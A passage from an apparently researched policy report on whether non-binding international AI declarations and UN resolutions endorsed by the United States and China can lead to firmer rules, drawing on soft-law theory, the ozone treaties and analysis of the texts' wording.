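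Rules on trade in hazardous chemicals began as voluntary standards, which two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Environment Programme, issued in 1985 and 1987. Countries then ran a voluntary scheme that let importers refuse certain chemicals, so negotiators had seen the rule in use before governments made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. China later ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

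Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that punishing a breach often hurts the punisher too. If breaking a binding rule always brings retaliation, and some breaches are accidents or misunderstandings, both sides may prefer a softer rule, even if they break it a little more often. This reasoning fits the United States and China, whose trade restrictions on each other tend to cost both money.

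None of this shows that non-binding texts turn into binding ones. Lipson concluded that most informal bargains are "simply not the beginning of a more inclusive process of cooperation". Governments often choose an informal agreement to stop it from spreading to other subjects or becoming a precedent. He does accept that old adversaries usually start with informal, low-level talks, and that summit discussions can lay the groundwork for an arms treaty. Koremenos (2014) noted that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested his ideas. The theory therefore gives good reasons to start with a non-binding text, but no estimate of how often doing so leads to anything further.

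### Legal form and substance

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from its depth and its provisions for monitoring. He treats depth and monitoring as matters of degree but considers an agreement either binding or not, so he sees little value in the term "soft law".

The United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 2002, but it codified cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. By contrast, governments around the world put the Basel Accord's standards for how much capital banks should hold into their banking rules, even though the committee that wrote the accord says its conclusions have no legal force.

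AI agreements could therefore become stricter without becoming treaties. A voluntary text committing the United States and China to report serious AI accidents to each other within three days would probably be a bigger step than a treaty repeating the New Delhi principles. Raustiala also suggests that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so agreements tend to require more of weak states than of strong ones. An AI agreement could therefore become much stricter for most of its members without requiring anything new of the United States and China, the two members that matter most.

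### What a text would have to change

In the earlier numerical example, each power gains B from a common rule, and their own rules start D apart. A common rule can suit both only if D is at most twice B, so a text helps if it raises B or lowers D.

Suppose a common rule is worth 4 to each power and their own rules are 10 apart. Each would lose 5 by meeting in the middle, so no deal is possible. If both come to think a common rule is worth 5.5, each gains 0.5 by meeting in the middle. Each also gains 0.5 if the value stays at 4 but their own rules move to 7 apart, because each then loses only 3.5.

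A text can also make bargaining easier, but this matters only if both powers would benefit from a deal before counting the burden of negotiating it. When B is 4 and D is 6, a rule in the middle is worth 1 to each power. They won't pursue it if each loses 1.2 by negotiating, but they will if that loss falls to 0.5.

The text also has to make up for any harm it does. If endorsing it uses up 1 unit of credit with the powers' audiences, as Dimitrov's argument implies, B falls from 4 to 3. With D at 10, B must then rise by more than 2 before a rule becomes possible. Without the text, a rise of just over 1 would have been enough. Defenders have suggested several ways a text could raise B.

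### Shared terms and regular meetings

If two governments have already accepted the same terms, their negotiators can spend less time on definitions and more on what the rule should be. An agreed phrase or number can also become what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station without having discussed it. Focal points help most when the parties want to agree and don't much mind which option they choose. If a declaration had worked this way, its wording would appear in later agreements and national laws, and governments would argue less about what it meant.

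Regulators in rival countries can settle on the same threshold for AI through national rules, without a joint declaration. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ computing operations used in training as an emerging standard for deciding which AI models need extra scrutiny. President Biden used the figure in a 2023 executive order. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports similar figures in South Korean and Chinese rules and in a draft American bill. The number will need revising as training becomes more efficient. In their joint diplomacy, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments could not agree on a name for their AI dialogue in September 2026.

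Regular meetings might make each deal easier to reach than the last. Robert Keohane argued in 1982, in another article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, that standing international arrangements supply information and make bargaining easier. Once meetings are regular, governments don't have to negotiate over whether to meet or whom to invite. Officials get to know their counterparts and learn what they will refuse, so a proposal that was once too much trouble becomes worth trying.

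These texts would be succeeding as building blocks if later meetings produced more specific agreements with less preparation. The number of meetings is not evidence of success, as the UN forest forum has shown over 25 years. The AI summits also lack some of the features Keohane had in mind. They have taken place about six, nine and twelve months apart, each with a new host and no permanent secretariat, so much of what officials learn at one summit is probably lost before the next.

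### Evidence that both sides accept

A text can set up a scientific body, as the 2025 UN resolution did. Scientists from rival countries then review the same studies and report where they agree. If the report leads a government to take seriously a danger it had dismissed, that government will value a common rule more. But a good panel might also find that a danger is smaller than people feared, and governments would then value a common rule less.

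The best evidence that a panel had worked would be a government accepting a finding inconvenient for it. Citations alone are weaker evidence, because governments readily quote science that suits them.

Panels help with disagreements about facts, and some disputes about AI are largely factual, though no study will settle whether the state should control what people read or which country should lead in AI. GCSP calls the loss of control over highly autonomous systems the most debated of the catastrophic risks and describes the science as uncertain. That makes this risk a suitable subject for a panel, whose findings could change what governments want.

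### Promises that people at home can quote

Once a government has endorsed a principle, critics such as legislators, campaigners and officials in other ministries can cite it against the government, which then has to change course or explain why the principle doesn't apply. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted its human rights passages to their governments.

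In the United States, members of Congress and campaign groups can quote such texts openly. Independent campaigners in China have far less freedom, so the texts would probably be quoted mostly by officials, in arguments between ministries that outsiders rarely see. Any public evidence will therefore come mainly from the United States, even if the effect is the same in both countries.

The wording also has to be specific enough to show when a government has broken its promise. It is hard to prove that a government has betrayed "trustworthy AI". A promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons is much more useful to an official who objects to a plan that leaves humans out. Embarrassment puts only limited pressure on governments, though. Lipson argues that a government stakes less of its reputation on an informal promise, so it also loses less by ignoring one. Convincing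 evidence that these texts influence policy would be a policy that changed after a critic cited one, particularly if that critic had been losing the argument.

### Resolutions as evidence of custom

International law includes unwritten rules, known as customary law. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, is a common practice but not customary law, because nobody thinks governments are legally obliged to do it.

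General Assembly resolutions can help show what states believe the law to be. Raustiala notes that non-binding pledges have sometimes provided such evidence for a new rule of customary law. In its 1996 opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that non-binding resolutions can sometimes have "normative value" and that a series of them may show a legal belief forming gradually. To judge a particular resolution, the Court said, one has to look at its content, how the Assembly adopted it, and whether states regard that content as law.

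The Court then applied this test to a long series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal, and the resolutions failed it. Many states had voted against them or abstained. Several powerful states still relied on nuclear deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that using the weapons would always be unlawful.

The General Assembly adopted the AI resolutions without a vote, which avoids the problem of opposing votes, but the resolutions meet the rest of the test for customary law less well. A delegation that stays silent during a consensus hasn't said that it considers itself legally bound, and the resolutions mostly encourage states to act rather than declare what the law is. States also have hardly any practice on many of the subjects the resolutions cover. The International Court of Justice held in the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases that the practice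 should include the states whose interests are specially affected, so a custom about the most advanced AI could hardly form without the United States and China.

Signs of change would include governments defending their use of AI in legal terms and protesting against other countries' conduct as unlawful. Custom is probably the slowest and least promising way to establish a rule on AI.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

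In the framework-and-protocol method, governments first agree on a general text and a procedure, then add specific rules. The standard example of its success is the protection of the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, governments disagreed over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and several others wanted to ban most spray cans containing CFCs, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, as one would expect from Drezner's theory.

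The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left this dispute unresolved. It committed countries to doing research, sharing information and taking "appropriate measures", but set no limit on CFCs. It also created a regular conference and a procedure for adopting protocols, which are further treaties with specific rules. Countries at the meeting that adopted the convention also asked the UN's environment agency to organise talks on a CFC protocol, if possible by 1987.

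Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the century. The parties could tighten these limits later without negotiating a new treaty, and they soon moved to a complete phase-out.

Meanwhile, in May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits after concluding that substitutes were feasible at the right price. In terms of the two-power example, a common rule had become more valuable and cheaper to adjust to. The convention caused neither change, but it had a forum, a procedure and a target date ready when governments' interests shifted. This is a more modest and more believable claim than that the first text created the agreement.

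The Vienna Convention was a treaty, so critics can argue that it offers little evidence about declarations. But legal duties under the convention can't explain how the Montreal Protocol came about, because the convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol. The forum and the mandate to negotiate mattered more, and a non-binding text can provide both. The treaty form may still have helped by showing that governments took the subject seriously enough to ratify something.

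Starting with a general framework and adding specific rules later can also fail. The 1992 climate convention took this approach, but the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol that followed it, and the protocol set no emission limits for China. The early sign that the ozone framework might lead to something more was an instruction to negotiate a particular rule by a particular date, whereas participants at the AI summits have mostly just scheduled further summits.

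### Who makes the case for AI

The host of the first summit presented it as a beginning. The Bletchley Declaration described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", and the countries that endorsed it agreed to meet again. The World Internet Conference, based in China, similarly presents the UN's AI resolutions as successive steps towards a global system with the UN at its centre.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "coordination", in which governments acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from "collaboration", in which they do something together. The Seoul ministerial statement was coordination, while joint testing of a model by the American and British safety institutes was collaboration. The building-block argument works for the United States and China only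 if coordination leads to collaboration.

They find that scientists in the two countries already work together a great deal, but that the governments do so much less. They suggest starting with research on ways for each side to verify what the other is doing with AI. This would be an unusually valuable first step, because an agreement on military AI will probably fail without some way to detect cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly jointly tested methods for verifying nuclear explosions, which helped later arms control agreements.

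Belfield gives the most detailed path from the summits to an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Government safety institutes would first test the most advanced models and expand their international network. Countries would then use the summits to develop safeguards, monitor compliance with them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the existing bodies to create pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from free-riding.

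But this path starts among American allies. China was not in the network of safety institutes that Belfield describes, and the plan's main incentive is access to advanced chips, which countries without approved regulation could not import. That resembles Drezner's club standards. If the plan succeeded, it would show that summits can help build institutions, but not that a declaration endorsed by both rivals leads to a rule that both accept. The plan also depends on the largest models continuing to need vast computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the case for the plan.

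Other researchers look for existing agreement to build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. They rated how closely the two countries agreed on each type of risk, and found at least moderate overlap on every major type except privacy. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. The overlap is more convincing as a result, since it isn't just diplomatic politeness. However, their analysis of the American side relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

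By 2026 some writers thought the powers were moving toward agreement on the worst risks in particular. GCSP lists four such risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It argues that countries rarely begin with a complete system of rules for a new technology. In aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. For AI, it proposes testing models before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

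Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), by the political economist J.P. Singh, is less encouraging about the two powers. Singh's team used software to group the topics in more than 70 national AI strategies. European and Latin American countries formed clusters, but neither the United States nor China grouped with any other country. Both countries' strategies were mainly about global dominance, research and scientific expertise, but countries with very similar strategies can still be far apart if each aims to come first. Singh thinks something like global cooperation is already happening as other countries learn from each other, which would mean that cooperation is developing largely without the United States and China.

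These findings may be compatible, because two governments can agree about which AI accidents would be terrible for both while competing over almost everything else.

### Recording agreement or causing it

The main objection is that a text may only record an agreement that would have existed anyway. In a 1996 article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties largely because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done without them.

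Much of the AI evidence is open to this objection. GCSP itself describes the new rules in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi as emerging "independently". Siddiqui and colleagues found one of the strongest overlaps in transparency towards users, but the Chinese rules from 2021 and the American framework from January 2023 that they cite both predate the Bletchley Declaration. Both came after the G20 principles, which also call for transparency, but that doesn't prove the principles influenced them.

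China has even moved towards a text that it did not endorse, the Seoul ministerial statement, which called for work on thresholds at which the risks from advanced models would become severe. According to GCSP, the Shanghai AI Lab now requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. The lab's requirement can't be a result of the Chinese government endorsing the statement.

The best argument that such texts are early building blocks is that governments can't make much use of an agreement they don't know they have. Suppose the United States and China would each hold back a dangerous AI system if confident that the other would do the same. Both could hold this view for years and still build the system, because neither knows what the other thinks. Each government learns from a joint text where the other stands, and also that the other knows its own position. So a text that only records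 agreement could still change what they do.

A joint text is informative when neither side gains by lying. Both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a virus, and neither benefits from falsely saying so. But a government that secretly planned to build a new weapon would benefit if its rival held back, so it would endorse the same text as an honest government. Joint texts are therefore more informative about shared dangers than about military advantage, unless each side can check on the other.

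Researchers could test the objection by taking subjects on which the two countries agreed to about the same extent in 2024 and comparing those the joint texts cover with those they leave out. If the texts have an effect, rules on the covered subjects should become firmer sooner. The comparison would still overstate that effect if diplomats had picked subjects on which they already expected progress.

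## What the texts ask of the states that endorsed them

It would be hard to show that the United States or China has broken any of these agreements. That could be because both governments take them seriously, or because they contain such minimal commitments that they are hard to break.

### Why full compliance can prove little

By the early 1990s, some lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states keep most of their international agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that most breaches are unintentional and caused by unclear wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that finding but disagreed with the conclusions drawn from it.

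Governments choose which agreements to join and rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that an agreement demands much of them. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make equally few mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras choose their own programmes, and that those with less time to rehearse choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

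Judging a record of compliance requires knowing how difficult the agreement was to comply with. Downs and his co-authors measure this by depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. Since nobody can observe what the state would have done, they suggest two rough substitutes, which are what it was doing when it signed and where its behaviour was already heading.

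Deeper agreements are also harder to sustain. In the model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country goes back to high tariffs for a while. With these numbers, a 5% cut survives if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ended, the largest cut that would survive is about 37%. A declaration on AI has no agreed penalty, so by this reasoning it will hold only if neither government gains much by ignoring it, or if embarrassment is penalty enough.

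Downs and colleagues limited their argument to agreements that ask states to reduce something each would rather keep, such as tariffs or arms. An agreement between two governments on a common format for reporting AI accidents could be useful and still easy to keep, because neither would gain anything by secretly using a different format.

The two governments were already doing a fair amount on AI, and the texts had depth only if they called for more. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes the order as setting up monitoring of advanced model development and funding ways to test models and mark AI-generated content. China had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and public generative AI services in July 2023.

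### Verbs and requests

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments mostly "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "note", which are verbs of opinion. They "resolve" four times: to work together, to intensify their cooperation, to support a network of scientific research, and to sustain a global dialogue. They promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced models. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The most specific request is for AI companies, which the governments encourage to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities".

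The UN General Assembly's American-led resolution of March 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, is much more detailed. It also has the strongest sentence in any of the four texts, which calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" any AI system that is "impossible to operate" within international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights.

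This sentence covers less than it seems to, because hardly any AI system is *impossible* to operate lawfully. The police can use the same face recognition software to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a protest. "Undue" risks would cover more, but nobody has the authority to decide which risks are undue. A government that took the sentence seriously might have to shut down a surveillance programme, which would be a major commitment, but a government could also read it narrowly and change nothing.

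The resolution lists seventeen measures for governments to promote, including testing AI systems before release, letting users report incidents, and labelling AI-generated content. The list would make a reasonable outline for an AI law, but the Assembly only "encourages" these measures, "where appropriate", in line with each country's priorities and circumstances. In the United States, Biden's order already covered several of them when the resolution was adopted in March 2024. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title also came from the order.

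President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ten months after the resolution was adopted. The United States was then no longer doing everything it had encouraged other states to do, so following the resolution would have required it to change its policy. The rescission was a small test of whether the resolution constrained American policy, and there is no sign that it did.

China's resolution of July 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also mostly "encourages" and "calls upon". Its most concrete request is that states, particularly developed countries and developing ones "in a position to do so", hold training courses, seminars and workshops for developing countries. China counts itself as a developing country, so it can present its help as generosity. Each power co-sponsored the other's resolution,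 which is a more active step than staying silent during a consensus. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* lists China among the 123 co-sponsors of the American text, and China Daily describes the United States as a last-minute co-sponsor of the Chinese one.

The New Delhi Declaration has the weakest verbs. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the endorsers "take note" of seven initiatives and guides. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging it without necessarily approving of it. The statement closest to a promise is that governments "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated nine days earlier, is the same apart from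 small corrections, so the wording did not result from a last-minute dispute at the summit. Earlier drafts may have been stronger.

### Dates, tasks and omissions

None of the four texts sets a deadline for governments to act on AI. At Bletchley, governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The American-led resolution refers to upcoming events already on the UN's calendar, and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention a next summit.

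The Chinese-led resolution sets the only deadline for a piece of work. It asks the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in acquiring AI skills and equipment. The report had to be funded from "existing resources", with no new money. The American-led resolution calls on the whole UN system to continue responding to AI within its existing mandates, and gives no office a new task.

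All four texts leave out military uses of AI. Both resolutions cover only the "non-military domain", and the two summit declarations never mention armed forces. This omission probably made agreement possible. The United States had launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and Breaking Defense reported that 45 other countries had joined it but China had not. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told reporters in July 2024 that the military side was also very important, and that China would support work on it elsewhere.

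Nobody is responsible for checking what governments do under any of these texts, and the definitions would be little help to an inspector. The Bletchley text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It is unclear whether "today" means November 2023, in which case the category now includes many ordinary models, or the day someone reads the declaration, in which case the category keeps changing. The American-led resolution explains "safe, secure and trustworthy" with more adjectives, such as "reliable", "ethical" and "responsible", which it doesn't define.

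On the summit's second day, a smaller group at Bletchley issued a separate statement on testing models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten governments, including the United States but not China, along with the European Union and ten AI companies. The two countries therefore shared a declaration of principles but not the statement on testing.

### Scores on the three scales

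Published classifications don't separate these texts by how much they require of states. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tabulates international AI instruments by legal force and membership, but puts all four summits in one row. The AGORA archive of AI policy documents, which includes *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49*, sorts its documents by theme. The scores below are therefore this report's own, and run from 0 to 2 on obligation, precision and delegation.

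- **Obligation:** 0 if governments only take note of measures or label them voluntary, 1 if they resolve to act or the text calls on them to act, 2 if they accept a legal duty.
- **Precision:** 0 if the text asks governments for no concrete measure, 1 if it names at least one, 2 if it also sets a number, a date or a clear test for the main ones.
- **Delegation:** 0 if no particular body gets a new task, 1 if one has to study or report on something, 2 if one can interpret the commitments or check on governments.

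| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 | 1 | 0 | Governments resolve to cooperate, and their agenda includes tools for safety testing |
| American-led resolution | 1 | 1 | 0 | Calls on states to stop some uses of AI, and lists measures such as labelling |
| Chinese-led resolution | 1 | 1 | 1 | Asks for training courses, and for a report from the Secretary-General |
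| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes note of voluntary initiatives |

By the same rules, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property would get 2 on every scale.

Some of these scores are arguable. A generous reader could give New Delhi a point for obligation because its endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding". The scale is also too coarse to show that the American-led resolution is far more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration. But no reasonable adjustment would give any of the four texts a 2. The most recent text also scores lowest, as one would expect from Drezner's theory, which is the opposite of hardening.

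### One phrase, two policies

In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, Qiu and Cheng (2026) counted words in 47 AI documents, mostly declarations, recommendations and technical standards. "Security" appears in 38 of them and "safety" in 36, and 33 refer to international human rights law. Qiu and Cheng argue that this agreement is partly superficial. One reason they give is that the documents prefer nouns like "protection" to verbs like "protect", which makes protection look like a settled fact instead of something somebody has to do. This is weak evidence, because official prose is full of nouns whatever the subject. Their broader point, that governments can use the same word for different policies, is easier to show from the American and Chinese texts.

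The usual Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure". The official Chinese version of the American-led resolution therefore uses *anquan* for "safe" and a word that normally means "reliable" for "secure".

Chinese and American policies on AI safety differ more than the two countries' words for it. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a Chinese standard requires developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. The standard lists 31 risks and covers the safety of ordinary users, but it gives priority to the political security of the regime. A chatbot that freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests would be considered unsafe in China but not in the United States. Biden's order focused more on models that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

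The two meanings overlap, since some of the 31 risks also appear in international standards. The American meaning has also changed, and by February 2025 the American and British governments were treating AI safety mainly as a security issue. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that a narrow definition might leave out problems such as biased decisions.

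"Human-centric" works similarly. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) recorded an American official telling reporters before the March 2024 vote that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be central" to the development of AI. Fu, presenting China's resolution, said that AI should be "human-oriented" and benefit humanity. A right gives a person a claim against the government, whereas a government can provide benefits as it sees fit. But the difference is mostly in the speeches. The Chinese-led resolution also includes "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", so China has endorsed the American emphasis on paper.

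The clearest case is the call in both resolutions for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The phrase is part of a long paragraph about companies, competition and opportunities for small firms in the American-led resolution, while the Chinese-led one has a separate paragraph for it that applies to the whole international community.

On 21 June 2024, ten days before the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, the US Treasury proposed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. ABC News reported that Fu attacked the proposal on the day of the adoption, saying such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. Within hours, then, China was holding the United States to the wording of a joint text, much as defenders of these texts hope will happen. The Treasury still issued the final rule that October. The United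 States could reply that restrictions on security grounds aren't discriminatory, and neither resolution rules that out.

Both resolutions qualify their capacity-building provisions in a similar way, encouraging the transfer of technology to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms". A government can endorse this wording and still refuse to export its best chips, because it hasn't agreed to any terms for them, though a poor country may read the wording as a commitment to share.

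Some of this vagueness must have been deliberate. American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries and worked from December 2023 to win China's support, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and people who spend months on a text know which words they have left vague. Vague wording let them finish the text, but it also meant that neither side could later prove a breach. The Bletchley negotiators were more candid in at least one place, where they agreed to build "risk-based policies" and added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", which lets each country choose its own approach.

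### What was new at Bletchley

Most of the Bletchley Declaration repeats what governments had already said together. Christodorescu and colleagues compared its list of important issues, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, with earlier international texts. All but one of the issues were already in the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 later endorsed those principles. The exception was manipulated or deceptive content.

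The passage on frontier AI was new. In it, the United States, China and the other participants accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mention both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do what people want. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the result the first international declaration on advanced AI safety. The group had some reason to judge the summits favourably, since organisers of earlier summits contributed to its work. But it included researchers from institutes in Beijing and Shanghai as well as Western ones, so the British hosts and people close to them aren't the only ones who think the summits achieved something.

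Each government had already said something similar on its own. Biden's order dealt with the risk that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes its support for discussions at the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments endorsed two weeks later, goes less far and relies on existing forums and future summits.

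After Bletchley, each government knew that the other was willing to acknowledge these dangers in public, which probably had some value. Neither gained any obvious military advantage from the admission, and each gave critics at home a sentence to quote against it.

The declaration also set out an agenda for "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". This was arguably its most substantial part, because governments that are content with their own experts don't need to build a common body of evidence with a rival. It didn't require either country to share data, but the 2025 UN resolution later gave a scientific panel a similar job.

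The New Delhi Declaration puts less emphasis on risk than the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley text uses "risk" or "risks" more than fifteen times, while the New Delhi text doesn't contain either word, or "safe", "safety" or "human rights". Governments affirmed at Bletchley that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

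The change has innocent explanations. The New Delhi text had about three times as many endorsers as the 2023 text, and India wanted the summit to focus on development. Velasco and colleagues had warned that the summit series might lose its focus on advanced AI if it covered too many other subjects. Even so, the United States and China jointly acknowledged less about the dangers of AI in 2026 than in 2023, when the models were far weaker.

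## Why each power endorsed some texts and refused others

The United States refused the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, under the same president. China endorsed both, but not the statement that ministers issued in Seoul in May 2024.

The earlier numerical example, in which endorsing a vague text was always worth 0.8, can account for such refusals with a small change. Suppose that refusing can also earn an amount of credit, R, from people who dislike these texts. A government then refuses if R is above 0.8. Even if R is zero, it will refuse if something in the wording makes the drawbacks of endorsing outweigh the 1 unit of credit that endorsing earns.

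A refusal could mean that the government objected to the wording or that refusing was popular. It could also mean that a new government with different supporters had come to power and would decide differently whatever the text said. A government that objects to wording should accept some texts and refuse others under the same leaders. One that refuses in order to please an audience should publicize the refusal to that audience. If who governs matters most, a country's choices should change after elections and not between them.

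### China's missing name in Seoul

Britain and South Korea split the May 2024 summit into a video session for leaders and a ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed the leaders' declaration (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China did not, but this wasn't really a refusal, because China wasn't in the leaders' session.

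The UK government's press release on the ministers' meeting, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, reports that China attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. It lists 27 countries and the European Union as endorsers of the ministers' statement. China is not on the list, and the press release gives no reason, so any motive is an inference.

China may have declined to endorse the statement because its content went further than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers agreed to develop proposals on when an AI model's abilities would pose "severe risks", for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon, in time for the Paris summit. A country that endorsed the statement and then contributed nothing could have expected awkward questions within nine months.

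China may also have stayed off the Seoul list because it was irritated at missing the leaders' session, but it had endorsed the Bletchley declaration after similar treatment. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley text and don't appear on the Seoul list, so a missing name may not always reflect a dispute about content.

### Two opposite reasons for refusing in Paris

France and India co-hosted the next summit, which ended on 11 February 2025 with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The statement had 61 backers, including China, by The Wire's count. The United States and Britain refused to endorse it.

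Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech to the summit, saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. This reason is documented, but it is an odd one because the statement imposed no regulation. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions a more specific objection, to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". That objection comes from press reports and not from an American official, but it is plausible, since three weeks earlier, on his first day in office, President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. The statement also listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities, which must have been unwelcome to the US government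 because American companies lead the market.

Whereas Vance worried about too many rules, Britain complained that the text was too thin. In a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Britain also signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it can't have objected strongly to the word "sustainable".

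Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesperson saying "This isn't about the US". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners.

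Britain's official explanation for refusing the Paris text was that it was too thin on governance and security. That became less convincing a year later, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is even thinner on both. It doesn't mention governance and has only a short passage on security. The American position had changed in the meantime, which fits the suspicion that it influenced Britain's decisions, but doesn't prove it.

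The refusals made endorsing the statement more valuable to China. Its ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, afterwards described China as "an active advocate and practitioner of global AI governance", according to Lokmat Times. He also called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, language that China uses to oppose American technology restrictions.

### The American rejection of global governance

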